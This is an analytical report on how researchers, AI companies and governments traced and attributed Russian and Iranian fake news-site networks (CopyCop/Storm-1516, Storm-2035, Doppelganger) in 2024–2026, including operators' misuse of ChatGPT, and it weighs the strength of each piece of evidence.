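Several of the items concern other parts of Russia's influence apparatus. InfoRos is a supposed news agency that Recorded Future believes is very likely run by GRU Unit 54777. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin used to finance, publishes accusations against Western governments. Portal Kombat is a network of websites that republishes pro-Russian material in many languages.

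| Type of evidence | What Recorded Future listed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Shared certificates, one Matomo server for twelve domains, some hosting in Russia | The sites belong together, and somebody runs them at least partly from Russia |
| Behavioural | CopyCop sites promoted InfoRos and the Foundation to Battle Injustice; Russian state accounts, Doppelganger and Portal Kombat promoted CopyCop | Shared aims, and possibly contact, with Russian state bodies |
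| Contextual | Dougan's work in Russia's interest since at least 2016; stories that suited Russian policy; a wider Russian push in the same months | A likely operator and a motive |
| Earlier reporting | Findings by Clemson, *The New York Times*, US officials and other researchers | Depends on the evidence behind each report |

The technical evidence in the table is the strongest, but it concerns only the sites and their operator. The case for a government sponsor rested on weaker evidence about who had promoted whom and who stood to gain. The earlier reporting also wasn't fully independent, because Recorded Future had started from Clemson's findings.

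These differences explain why Recorded Future, in May 2024, judged it "very likely" that CopyCop was operated from Russia but only a "realistic possibility" that the government supported or oversaw it. British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" for a chance of about 40 to 50 per cent, though Recorded Future gave no number.

### What the operators changed

The operators appear to have studied the findings. Recorded Future reported in June 2024 that they had registered 120 domains in May, none of which used the Matomo server. Dropping it removed the researchers' best clue, but the operators also lost their detailed visitor figures.

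Recorded Future found the new sites through registration patterns and the names of image files. When the operators copied an article, they usually copied its picture too and kept the file name, which often contained the original headline. Flyover Beacon and Harrisburg Chronicle, for instance, both uploaded a picture named after the *Epoch Times* headline about Senator Cornyn's terrorism warning. One such match could be a coincidence between unrelated plagiarists, but most of the new sites shared file names like this with each other or with the older sites.

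A new British site, UK Politicking, was still using the Moscow address that Recorded Future had published weeks earlier. The investigative group Bellingcat found that Dougan had shared the site in a Telegram post that was later deleted.

By 25 March 2025, according to the SGDSN report, VIGINUM had linked at least 293 current and former sites to the network through similarities in how their operators registered, configured and ran them. The oldest were personal sites that Dougan had publicly claimed. He had registered badvolf.com in April 2017 to sell computer equipment. VIGINUM concluded that he was responsible for registering and maintaining the CopyCop infrastructure and might also help make the false stories. It attributes to him at least 84 registrations made on 10 May 2024 alone.

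VIGINUM noticed that the operators had stopped making the mistakes described in public reports. They used Cloudflare more and gave almost every site a different WordPress design, which weakened some of the evidence. On 19 June 2024, for example, somebody registered ensemble-24.fr, which copied the look of President Macron's electoral coalition and offered voters a "Macron bonus" of 100 euros for their support. The site's IP addresses were linked to a fake Berlin weekly and were close in number to those of another CopyCop site, but neighbouring addresses often mean only that two customers chose the same hosting company. VIGINUM had high confidence in the site's link to CopyCop, but it also pointed out that Microsoft and Recorded Future had reached the same conclusion.

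By 2026, most of the clues used in the first investigation were gone. DFRLab compared twelve English- and French-language sites associated with Storm-1516, most of which had published stories about Armenia, and found no shared tracking codes, IP addresses or certificates. Ten of the sites still formed a cluster, mainly because their pages had nearly the same underlying structure. On DFRLab's 0-to-100 scale of structural similarity, unrelated sites usually score below 50, but an Armenian site and a supposed Toronto newspaper scored 88.

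Much of this similarity came from Fox, a WordPress theme that anyone can buy. DFRLab considers a single shared theme typical of CopyCop, although VIGINUM had found a year earlier that the operators almost always varied their designs. The operators may have gone back to using one theme, or the two teams may have looked at different parts of the network.

DFRLab found a more distinctive trace in eighteen Armenian-language sites that another research group had attributed to Storm-1516. The image files on all eighteen had short random names drawn from the same unusual set of letters and digits. None of 43 other Armenian news sites had image names like these, so the eighteen probably received their articles from one custom-built publishing program. DFRLab adds that such evidence shows a common origin but does not, by itself, identify Storm-1516 or a named operator.

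DFRLab also ran the same tests on established Turkish news outlets that had carried some of the stories. Several shared IP addresses, but the addresses either belonged to Cloudflare or had been used by the sites at different times. Two published articles by the same author, which DFRLab attributed to ordinary syndication. An investigator who counted every match as evidence could have wrongly accused these outlets of belonging to the network.

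### The documents about the GRU

Belton's October 2024 article for *The Washington Post*, republished by the Maine newspaper *Sun Journal*, changed the case for a government sponsor. A European intelligence service had shown the *Post* more than 150 Russian documents, mostly from March 2021 to August 2024, about Dougan's dealings with two men in Moscow.

One was Valery Korovin, head of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a think tank founded by the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin. In 2019 Korovin had written to the Russian Defence Ministry proposing "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory". The other man appeared in the documents as Yury Khoroshevsky, the Center's deputy director. Two anonymous European security officials told the *Post* that this was a cover name for Yury Khoroshenky, an officer in GRU Unit 29155, which carries out sabotage and political interference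 abroad.

According to the documents, Khoroshenky paid money into Dougan's Moscow bank account from April 2022 and often met him and Korovin. He also set tasks, and once wanted Dougan and other foreign journalists in Moscow to report "within one hour" that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries in Ukraine, promising bonuses. In mid-2023 Dougan boasted to Korovin about DC Weekly's readership and said he was using AI to fill the site.

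In the spring of 2024, Dougan lost the Chicago Chronicle's domain and had difficulty using Western AI services, so he asked Korovin for money to build a server that could generate articles itself. The server was running by the summer. The documents show that some of Khoroshenky's payments came after these difficulties began.

If the documents are genuine, a GRU officer paid Dougan, gave him instructions and helped him get the equipment used for the sites. But most of the instructions the *Post* quotes are about war reporting, and none is an order to publish a particular story on a CopyCop site.

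The documents have limits as evidence. The intelligence service chose which ones to show and wanted to expose Russian interference. The *Post* didn't publish the collection, so outsiders can't examine it, and the identification of Khoroshenky depended on two unnamed officials. Even so, the documents persuaded some sceptics. Gnidaproject admitted in *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE* that, until the *Post*'s article appeared, its researchers had doubted that Korovin and his Center were involved.

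### Sanctions and an independent check

The US Treasury gave a similar account on 31 December 2024 in a press release, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, which announced sanctions on Korovin and the Center. It said that the Center had used generative AI to produce disinformation on the GRU's orders and with its money, which went towards the AI server, the rent of the apartment that housed it, and a network of at least 100 websites.

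The Treasury published no evidence. Its account is so similar to the *Post*'s that both may be based on some of the same intelligence. If so, the sanctions add an official endorsement but little new proof. The press release also doesn't name Dougan. Its phrase "U.S.-based facilitators" almost certainly refers to him, according to gnidaproject, but it is an odd description of a man who had lived in Moscow since 2016.

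VIGINUM tested the claims further but could not confirm that the Center, Khoroshenky or Unit 29155 was directly involved in Storm-1516. The SGDSN report does give several facts that support the *Post*'s account. The most useful is the programme of a conference at a Moscow university in October 2022, two years before the documents became public. It lists a Yury Timofeevich Khoroshyovsky as the Center's deputy director. Dougan and Korovin took part in the same conference.

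VIGINUM then searched leaked Russian databases for the same first name and patronymic with the surname Khoroshenky. It found a man born in 1978 and registered at the address of the GRU's headquarters. Journalists have used the same address to identify other GRU officers, including members of Unit 29155. VIGINUM could not verify that the entry was a mistake by a real officer, and in its summary it calls Khoroshenky only a "potential officer" of the unit.

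The Center, Dugin's international movement and a Fidel Castro Foundation also give the same office in central Moscow as their address. Dougan has made videos there, and the foundation's website was on CopyCop's infrastructure. These links show that the men moved in the same small circle, but not who gave the orders.

Governments described the same evidence with varying certainty, sometimes within a single document. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), issued on the day of VIGINUM's report, calls Storm-1516 a group "created by Russia" and two sentences later says it is "reportedly linked" to people close to the Russian government. The European Union was more careful when it sanctioned Dougan in December 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) says that he is "publicly accused" of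 running CopyCop and that reports link him to the GRU and the Center, "suggesting he receives Russian support and direction". It still holds him responsible for implementing, supporting or benefiting from Russian government policy, which is enough to impose sanctions.

By September 2025 Recorded Future had revised its judgement and considered the sites "very likely" operated by Dougan with support from the Center and the GRU. It relied on the *Post* and the Treasury for the GRU link. Its new technical evidence again concerned Dougan. The German page of Truefact, the network's invented fact-checking service, was on a Russian IP address that almost certainly also hosted several of his personal projects.

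By then an American company, two governments and the European Union had all connected CopyCop or Storm-1516 to Russian state bodies, but their attributions were not independent. VIGINUM and Recorded Future cite each other as well as the *Post* and the Treasury, and the EU refers in general terms to reports by authorities and investigators. The underlying evidence consists of the *Post*'s documents, whatever intelligence the Treasury holds, and VIGINUM's findings from public sources and leaked data. This is still a good case for GRU support, but a weaker one for the claim that the GRU directed the websites from day to day.

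Ukrainian intelligence also says that Unit 29155 financed the network's servers and AI tools, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, which describes a Bloomberg investigation. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its claim needs outside support, and the Treasury's account provides some. Russia also gave Dougan a state medal in December 2025, the same month the EU sanctioned him.

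### Dougan's denials

Dougan has answered the accusations at least twice, and his answers are inconsistent. In March 2024 *The New York Times* reported on the links between DC Weekly and newer sites such as The Miami Chronicle. Two days later, DC Weekly published a rebuttal. According to Recorded Future's summary, Dougan said in it that he was an American citizen and owned the new domains, and denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation.

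By October he was denying that he was behind sites such as DC Weekly at all. He told the *Post* that he didn't know Korovin or Khoroshenky and had no connection with the Russian government or its military intelligence. "No one sends me money for anything," he said. He described himself as an IT consultant for an American company and suggested that the documents were fabricated. He added that if the sites were "hypothetically" his, he would only be "fighting fire with fire", because the West was lying about everything. In the Sun Journal text, Korovin also called the claims absurd and Dugin denied any affiliation with the GRU. Khoroshenky didn't respond.

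His March answer is harder to dismiss. An American in Moscow could run pro-Russian sites out of conviction, and every technical trace that Clemson and Recorded Future had found by May 2024 is compatible with that. People who haven't seen the documents also can't rule out his claim that they are forgeries. His October answer is much less credible, because it contradicts his earlier claim to own the domains and because VIGINUM's report lists several events since 2021 that both he and Korovin attended. The report includes a photograph of the two men at one of these events.

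### Who else was involved?

Researchers disagree about whether Dougan still runs the websites. Gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, accepts that he ran them from late 2023 until late 2024 but found no clear evidence that he has done so since. It thinks he still helps to make the stories, because his voice is in one of the videos. Recorded Future's Truefact evidence suggests that he was still running at least some sites in 2025. The bulk-publishing program in the data that hackers took from his computers would also be consistent with his still running sites, though it doesn't show which ones he used it for.

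Gnidaproject examined leaked chats that appear to come from the account of Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration, the office that serves Vladimir Putin. In them, Zakharova shared reports on two Storm-1516 campaigns with someone who used the codename "Edward Bernays". The researchers' main conclusion is that the operation at least coordinates with her. They think "Bernays" is probably connected to the GRU, mainly because the two discussed sabotage in Western countries, but they concede that the GRU's exact role in Storm-1516 is "not entirely clear".

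An older dispute is whether the sites are linked to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg "troll factory" that Prigozhin owned and that interfered in earlier American elections. In March 2024, *The New York Times* cited researchers and US officials who linked the new websites to the IRA's remnants. Recorded Future looked for evidence of such a link and found only that the sites had promoted Prigozhin's Foundation to Battle Injustice. Microsoft, however, described Storm-1516 as a likely offshoot of the IRA.

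VIGINUM could not confirm everything Microsoft had claimed, but it found signs of cooperation with Project Lakhta, Prigozhin's wider influence organisation. On 20 October 2023 somebody registered azov-france.fr, a fake recruitment site for Ukraine's Azov unit that VIGINUM attributes to Lakhta with high confidence. Ten days later Storm-1516 released a video in which an Algerian man claimed to have joined Azov, apparently to publicise the site. The two operations worked together in the same way that December on a fake Ukrainian site about transgender people. According to the SGDSN report, this could not have happened without coordination. At least 17 of the news outlets that Storm-1516 used to launder its stories had also worked for Lakhta, including NetAfrique, the first to report the Cartier story.

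VIGINUM suggests that Storm-1516 took over some of Prigozhin's resources after his death in August 2023. But the first story on VIGINUM's list appeared on 20 August, three days before his plane crashed. The transfer may have begun before he died, since his media companies had started to close after his failed mutiny in June.

The two sides of the IRA dispute were partly describing different activities. Recorded Future examined the websites, where the technical evidence leads to Dougan in Moscow. Microsoft described how the stories are staged and spread, and its evidence pointed towards St Petersburg. Former IRA staff could have made the videos while Dougan supplied somewhere to publish them.

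## How were Iran's fake American news sites found and linked?

Four organisations uncovered Iran's fake American news sites in about a month, each using evidence that the others lacked. Microsoft described a small group of sites in August 2024 and named it Storm-2035. OpenAI found that people using ChatGPT to write for the sites were also writing posts for social media accounts that posed as voters. Meta linked one of those accounts to an older Iranian campaign, and a Washington research institute used shared hosting and other traces to add 14 more sites. Some of the best evidence about Storm-2035 is in company records that outsiders have never seen, whereas researchers had linked the CopyCop sites mostly through public traces.

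### Papers for the left and the right

According to Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), Storm-2035 consisted of four websites that posed as news outlets and addressed voters at opposite ends of American politics. Microsoft named three of them.

Nio Thinker, aimed at liberals, began publishing in late October 2023. It at first covered mainly the Israel-Hamas war and later turned to the American election, with long, sarcastic attacks on Donald Trump. One called him a "raving mad litigiosaur". Savannah Time claimed to be a trusted source of conservative news for Savannah, and focused on Republican politics and LGBTQ issues, especially gender reassignment.

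The third site, EvenPolitics, was older. The security company Mandiant reported on it in 2022, when the site covered that year's midterm elections with articles plagiarised from *Business Insider*, *The Guardian*, *The Hill* and *Newsweek*, according to CyberScoop. Its operators, like those of DC Weekly, were copying real journalism before ChatGPT existed. Twitter, now X, removed a network of fake accounts that promoted it, but EvenPolitics was still publishing about ten articles a week in August 2024.

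By 2024 the operators seem to have been using AI to disguise their copying. Microsoft found signs in the pages' source code and in the articles that they were using AI tools and search-engine plug-ins to write headlines, choose keywords and rephrase articles taken from American publications. The rephrasing hid the original source and helped the sites attract visitors from search engines. But Microsoft called the use of these tools only "likely", and it published neither the code nor any original article beside its rewritten version.

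Microsoft also didn't explain how it knew the operators were Iranian, and it didn't name a sponsor. It said the four sites were part of a wider campaign that had run since at least 2020, with more than a dozen covert news sites in French, Spanish, Arabic and English. It didn't name most of those sites.

Hardly anyone was promoting the American sites on social media, so their purpose was unclear. A comment quoted in KAXE's *Microsoft detects fake news sites linked to Iran aimed at meddling* (2024) suggests that Iran set them up in case it later carried out a hacking operation. Another Iranian group had sent a phishing email to a presidential campaign that June, and an established news site would have been a convenient place to publish anything it stole.

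### What OpenAI's records added

OpenAI began its own investigation from Microsoft's report. A week after that report, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to write for five sites. Microsoft had already named three of these sites. The other two were Teorator, which published far-right conspiracy theories, and Westland Sun, which addressed Muslims in Michigan. One of these two may have been Microsoft's unnamed fourth site.

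The ChatGPT users generated English articles for the websites, typically 700 to 900 words long, and short comments in English and Spanish for more than a dozen invented people on X and one on Instagram. Some of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives, so one post carried the hashtag #DumpTrump and another #DumpKamala. The operators produced some comments by asking ChatGPT to reword other people's posts. The accounts also posted about fashion and beauty, perhaps to look like ordinary users.

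OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) describes this as the first time anyone had connected the websites with the social media accounts. Outsiders would have struggled to do so because an X account has no hosting server or tracking code to compare with a website's, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone was sharing the sites' articles on social media. The only link between them was ChatGPT, which the operators used to write the text for both.

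A provider can make this kind of link by searching its model's past output for a published article, finding the account that requested it, and then searching social media for other texts that account requested. OpenAI hasn't said exactly how it made the link in August 2024, or whether anyone used a single account to generate both articles and comments.

Provider records also include text that was never published. After Microsoft's report, one user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI didn't find the article online. The request shows that at least one user was following public reports about the operation and wanted to present its exposure as a success. The intended audience could have been the public or the user's superiors.

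### The Scottish account

The Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence. Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024) reported that after OpenAI shared its findings with other companies, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign that targeted people in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected that campaign with Storm-2035 before.

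Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) describes the earlier network. In December 2021, the company removed eight Facebook accounts and 126 Instagram accounts, which it linked to people in Iran, some of whom had a background in teaching English as a foreign language. OpenAI's case study dates the removal to December 2022, but Meta published its report eleven months before that.

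Meta's confirmation strengthened the case that the operators were Iranian. OpenAI's October report cites Microsoft and Meta for the operation's origin, without adding evidence of its own. Meta had investigated the Scottish network separately, nearly three years earlier, but it didn't say what linked the Instagram account to that network.

### From five sites to 19

On 6 September, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024) published a list of 19 domains that it considered a single Iranian network. The list included the five domains that OpenAI had listed. Eight of the sites focused particularly on the American election, and most of these were aimed at a specific group of voters.

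| Outlet | Apparent audience | Publicly added to the network by |
|---|---|---|
| Nio Thinker | Liberals | Microsoft |
| EvenPolitics | Liberals | Microsoft |
| Savannah Time | Conservatives in Savannah | Microsoft |
| Teorator | The far right | OpenAI |
| Westland Sun | Muslims in Michigan | OpenAI |
| Afro Majority | African Americans | FDD |
| Not Our War | Military veterans | FDD |
| La Línea Roja | Spanish speakers | FDD |

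Afro Majority criticised Trump and supported Kamala Harris. It also called a statement by Iran's supreme leader about American student protesters "a profound act of empathy". Not Our War attacked both parties and American democracy. The other eleven sites were mostly for readers outside the United States, and one, Herald Alba, promoted Scottish independence.

FDD linked the sites through their hosting servers, the email addresses used to create them and their broken links to social media pages. Three weeks later, FDD's *How U.S. Adversaries Undermine the Perception of Election Integrity* (2024) gave more detail. The sites shared servers then and had done so before. Many used the same WordPress page builder, Elementor, and its Hello Elementor theme. They usually credited articles to unnamed staff.

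Elementor and its theme are among the most popular WordPress products, so using them is almost no evidence of who runs a site. Broken social media icons are also common, because many templates include icons that careless owners never link to accounts. The email addresses are better evidence, since somebody had to choose them, but FDD found a pattern in only "several" of the domains and didn't describe it.

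The shared hosting would be strong evidence if few unrelated sites used the same servers, but FDD's announcement did not give the servers' addresses or the number of other sites on them. The sites' shared history of moving between servers is more persuasive, because unrelated customers seldom move together, although a hosting company can move all its customers at once.

Linvill and Warren (2024), researchers at Clemson University, repeated part of the check in *What’s Hiding Under the Kilt?*. They found that the three sites Microsoft had named shared one IP address with several others, including Not Our War, which also ran the same version of WordPress with the same plug-ins. Unrelated sites could easily share a theme but are less likely to share a whole set of plug-ins, though a web designer might install one favourite set for many clients.

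Reports from OpenAI and Meta later supported more of FDD's list. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote for entities that included al-Sarira, La Línea Roja and Critique Politique, three of the sites FDD had added. In May 2025, Meta's *First Quarter Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) linked a fourth, Israel Boycott Voice, to a network run from Iran and aimed at Azeri speakers in Azerbaijan and Turkey. Meta found links between that network and Storm-2035 but didn't describe them.

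This makes four of the 14 sites that FDD had added. The companies may have started from FDD's list, but they still had to find matching activity in their own records. The links to the other ten, including Afro Majority and Not Our War, are based on public traces and content. These sites may well belong to the network, but this is less certain than it is for Nio Thinker.

The sites' content would not have reliably shown which ones belonged to the network. Savannah Time called the death of Iran's president Ebrahim Raisi a "tragedy" and repeatedly urged diplomacy with Tehran, unusual positions for a supposedly conservative Georgia paper. But Teorator criticised Iran's allied militias and Iranian immigrants, so its readers would have had no reason to suspect Iran. Only OpenAI's records and the site's hosting linked it to the network.

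### FDD's policy position

FDD calls itself nonpartisan, but it argues for tougher measures against Iran. The brief that announced the 19 sites also urged Washington to seize them, impose sanctions and indict the people responsible. In January 2026, FDD researcher Max Lesser made a similar recommendation, calling for more sanctions on the online staff of the Basij, an Iranian paramilitary force (Lesser and Riofrio, 2026).

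FDD's position gives it a reason to publicise Iranian operations, and it might be tempted to include doubtful sites. This matters most for claims that depend on details FDD hasn't published, such as the email pattern. Other researchers can check the hosting themselves, as Linvill and Warren did for Not Our War. FDD doesn't exaggerate the sites' success. Its *Foreign Malign Election Meddling Persists but Struggles to Gain Traction* (2024) reported that most of the eight American-focused sites had too few visitors for a traffic-measuring service to track.

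### The link to the Revolutionary Guards

Linvill and Warren went further than Microsoft or OpenAI by looking for a sponsor. They found one story on Not Our War that had spread on social media. It was published on 16 November 2023 and claimed that anonymous American officers at the Souda Bay naval base in Crete had revealed how the United States was helping Israel choose targets in Gaza. Linvill and Warren say the story appears to have been fabricated.

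From 19 November, a network of more than 80 X accounts posing as British people promoted the story. 35 of them posted about Souda Bay, using hashtags that nobody outside the network used. On 20 November, IUVM Press published the article word for word. IUVM, the International Union of Virtual Media, is an Iranian influence operation. The US Justice Department seized its domains in 2020, saying that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, was behind them. Within another day, the story was on sites that claimed to be Indonesian, Nigerian and Italian. This is the layering stage of narrative laundering, though these sites had little credibility of their own.

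Linvill and Warren concluded that the IRGC, or someone acting for it, ran the X accounts. They also noticed that the accounts attacked Israel's athletes with the phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood" just after it appeared on an IUVM site. Neither clue is conclusive, since anyone can copy an article or a slogan. Not Our War had almost no readers, however, so it seems unlikely that IUVM found the story by chance within four days.

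OpenAI later found a more direct connection in its February 2025 case, where one of the five accounts had been used to write French texts for Critique Politique and English articles for IUVM Press. OpenAI concluded only that the two operations might be related, "at least on the operator level".

Its caution seems right, because some of the five accounts used ChatGPT mainly to prepare English and Spanish lessons. The lessons recall the language teachers Meta had found behind the Scottish network and suggest that some operators worked part-time. A freelance writer could serve two networks with different sponsors. The evidence that IUVM and Storm-2035 shared at least one worker is therefore stronger than the evidence that the IRGC directed both.

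### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI has published its conclusions about Storm-2035 but not the records behind them. In August 2024 it listed the five domains and showed a few sample posts, but it didn't list the X accounts or say how many ChatGPT accounts it had banned. The X accounts were apparently already inactive. Outsiders could visit the websites and compare their hosting, but they couldn't test OpenAI's main contribution, the link between the sites and the social media accounts.

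They would want to check the timing, among other things. Anybody can paste a Nio Thinker article into ChatGPT and ask for a new version, which would leave similar text in that person's records. A match shows who wrote the article only if ChatGPT produced the text before the site published it. OpenAI presumably checked this, but it gave no times.

Matches can also be inexact. The person writing for Critique Politique and IUVM seems to have reworded ChatGPT's text before publishing it, possibly to avoid detection. OpenAI used its own models to compare the meaning of the two versions and concluded that one was very probably a rewrite of the other. But two articles can resemble each other because they cover the same event, and OpenAI didn't publish the versions, so readers can't compare them.

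OpenAI has good reasons to withhold its logs, since they contain private conversations and would show operators how it caught them, but this means outsiders have to trust the company on the most important points. The companies' statements are also not fully independent confirmations. OpenAI started from Microsoft's report and Meta from OpenAI's information, so an early mistake could have passed from one to the next. Only the findings each company added from its own records count as new evidence.

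Even complete records would show only what an account did, not necessarily who was using it or who was paying. Connection data can also mislead. In early 2025, for example, Meta found a Romanian network that used proxies, which are computers that hide a user's real internet address. Operators who run a model on their own machines leave no provider records.

### After the exposure

The websites kept publishing after OpenAI banned the accounts. FDD counted 39 election-related articles on Westland Sun between 20 August and 30 September 2024, and 20 on Nio Thinker in the last 20 days of September. Savannah Time published an article under the name of Mike Rogers, a former Michigan congressman who hadn't written it. The operators had evidently found another way to produce articles, whether with new accounts, a different model or their own writing. They had never needed much text compared with DC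 Weekly, which had published more stories in a day than any of these sites did in a month.

The operators also returned to ChatGPT. In June 2025, OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) described new accounts whose users wrote prompts in Persian and asked for about a dozen posts at a time in English or Spanish. The language of the prompts is useful evidence of origin because an operator has less reason to plant a false clue in a prompt, which nobody outside OpenAI is likely to read, than in a published article.

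The posts appeared on X under the names of invented people in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Many of the accounts had profile pictures of young women whose phones hid their faces. They posted about Latino rights, Scottish independence, Irish reunification and Iran's military strength. One account that usually posed as Scottish posted in Spanish, probably by mistake.

This time OpenAI found no website articles, and it thought the operators were trying harder to separate their different kinds of work. If so, they had removed the connection that exposed them in 2024. A provider can't link a fake news site to a fake voter if the operators write for each with unconnected accounts or different companies' models.

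In late 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified four X accounts that posed as young people from Northern Ireland and used ChatGPT to write in favour of Irish reunification. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani* that OpenAI and Clemson consider the accounts part of the same operation, Storm-2035, which he describes as affiliated with the IRGC.

*From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) attributes at least 62 accounts to the IRGC. Some wrote in Spanish and claimed to be in Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile, and others wrote in English and claimed to be in Scotland, England or Ireland. The Jerusalem Post reports that all of them switched to defending Iran when war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. Accounts posing as Texans, Chileans and Scots that all adopt Tehran's arguments at once are probably directed by the same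 source, even though many real people also began posting about the war.

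## What did court records, leaked files and company records show about other 2024 networks?

The FBI investigated Doppelganger, the Russian operation that both cloned real news sites and invented new ones. The FBI could legally require companies to hand over records, a power that the outside researchers who traced Iran's fake news sites did not have. It also obtained internal files from one of the operation's contractors. An FBI agent set out the results in the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), a 277-page filing supporting a request to seize 32 domains.

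Doppelganger's main contractors openly advertised publicity and technology services. Investigators found similar firms behind three other networks in 2024, Stop News, Zero Zeno and GLASSBRIDGE, but found it harder to show who had hired those firms.

### Clones and invented outlets

According to the affidavit, two Moscow companies made the clones: the Social Design Agency (SDA), which specialises in election campaigns, and Structura, a technology company. Ilya Gambashidze founded both. The agent attributes the invented outlets to a third organisation, ANO Dialog, which began in 2019 under the supervision of the Russian Presidential Administration.

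The clone of *The Washington Post* had the paper's logo and layout, and its menus linked to the real site. Its articles carried the name and photograph of a real reporter. The articles opened only from full links, which the operators spread through fake social media accounts and advertisements. Anyone who typed in just the clone's domain name saw a blank page or an error message. Search engines generally didn't list the clones.

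Each invented outlet had its own subject or audience. Warfare Insider covered the military, and 50 States of Lie advertised stories about American scandals. DFRLab's *Doppelganger* describes three more that the operators aimed at particular groups of Americans. MyPride looked like a site for gay and transgender readers, but it ran a headline complaining of "LGBTQIA+ Propaganda" in television shows. Holy Land Herald addressed Jewish Americans. Cropmarket Chronicles claimed to cover farming in Texas, but its menu listed gun control and migration. It reworked an article from the American broadcaster NPR about discrimination against Black farmers, and copied one from *China Daily* that dismissed worries about Chinese-owned farmland. DFRLab doesn't attribute the rewriting to AI.

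The organisations may have divided the work less clearly than the agent suggests. The same articles appeared on clones and on invented outlets. An early SDA plan proposed two news sites, which the agent thinks were RRN, the best-known invented outlet, and a German one called Journalisten Freikorps. Cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser, show that somebody probably used the same device for Journalisten Freikorps' email account and an SDA employee's. EU DisinfoLab attributes both RRN and the clones to SDA. SDA therefore probably helped with at least some of the invented outlets, whichever organisation formally ran them.

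### Where Doppelganger used AI

The clearest evidence of AI-generated text concerns the invented outlets. OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) describes four clusters of accounts that OpenAI banned. One cluster translated articles from Russian into English and French, and many of the translations appeared on RRN. The Russian texts seem to have been original compositions, so AI was used here to translate articles rather than to rewrite them, as at DC Weekly. Another cluster generated and corrected French articles for the site franceeteu.today. A third turned articles from Grenzezank, a German-language outlet, into short Facebook posts. The last produced comments in five languages for X and the humour site 9GAG, where the operators posted them with memes and videos that apparently came from elsewhere.

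The affidavit adds that somebody bought several OpenAI accounts to generate and edit articles and comments for RRN and other Doppelganger sites. The accounts used five email addresses. One shared cookies with RRN's email account. Another, registered to "White Seo", shared cookies with 37 other addresses, nearly all named after invented outlets such as Holy Land Herald and MyPride. These links are good evidence that whoever set up the outlets' email also had access to ChatGPT, but they don't show that ChatGPT wrote any particular article on Holy Land Herald, and the agent doesn't identify one.

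The evidence is weaker for Election Watch, another invented outlet. Recorded Future suspected in December 2023 that AI had written Election Watch's articles because they scored high on AI-detection tools and had some typical features of AI text. Its analysts could not confirm this, according to CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience*.

DFRLab found an AI-generated image on the *Washington Post* clone that showed Joe Biden losing a race to Donald Trump. Neither DFRLab nor the FBI shows that AI wrote the clones' articles. The FBI found at least 27 invoices for translation services among SDA's files, listing file names that appear to match the clones' headlines. One invoice, dated 18 December 2023, lists "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", which is almost the same title as an article on the *Washington Post* clone. SDA was evidently paying for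 translation, though the translators may have used machine translation without listing it on the invoices.

Doppelganger also seems to have used AI for Facebook advertisements. Records that the FBI obtained from Meta showed images and videos, apparently made with AI, that attacked American politicians. The operators had registered some of the accounts under names such as CNN California and California BBC.

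### Records that only the FBI could demand

The FBI could get the registrars' customer files, which included payments and the IP address of each login, information that nobody could have learned by examining the websites. The customer who leased Le Vinaigre, a French scandal site, claimed to be Jay Rom of Broken Bow, Nebraska. The customer who leased Holy Land Herald gave an address in Kansas City but named Germany as the country. On 16 June 2023 and again three days later, both customers logged in through the same server in Estonia.

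The agent concluded that only people in the operation could use this server, because so many Doppelganger accounts had used it. That reasoning is slightly circular for the customer who leased Truth Gate, Shadow Watch and Artichoc, because the server is also the main evidence that this customer's account belongs to Doppelganger. The links to Le Vinaigre and Holy Land Herald are firmer, since the cookies connect both to the "White Seo" account.

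The FBI could also compare company records with government records. A woman with a Moscow address had registered RRN's first domain, and the telephone number on RRN's Google account matched the one in her applications for American visas. According to the affidavit, she used RRN's email address to register the domain in June 2022, but Google gave July 2023 as the date the address was created. She may have updated her contact details later, or one of the dates may be wrong.

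Investigators learned less from the payments. Customers using false identities had leased many of the clones' domains with cryptocurrency. The FBI traced these payments to a trading account belonging to a Russian whom it calls Konstantin, and interviewed him in March 2024. He said that he exchanged currency for strangers and didn't know where their money came from. The agent's legal argument required only that the money had come from abroad, so the trace was enough for that purpose, but it didn't identify who had paid.

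### The Kremlin meetings

Most of the evidence about the sponsor came from SDA's internal files. Gambashidze kept notes of at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In the notes he repeatedly mentions "SVK", whom the agent identifies as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, Putin's first deputy chief of staff.

In these notes SVK acts much like an agency's client. On 16 April 2022 he heard proposals for propaganda about the war, and Gambashidze recorded his reactions, such as "well received" and "need to work". In July the group had persuaded him to target five countries, but he changed his mind, and they decided to concentrate on Germany. An August note mentions sending articles to his office, where three had been well received. Another, from January 2023, reads, "They are expecting fake news from us every day."

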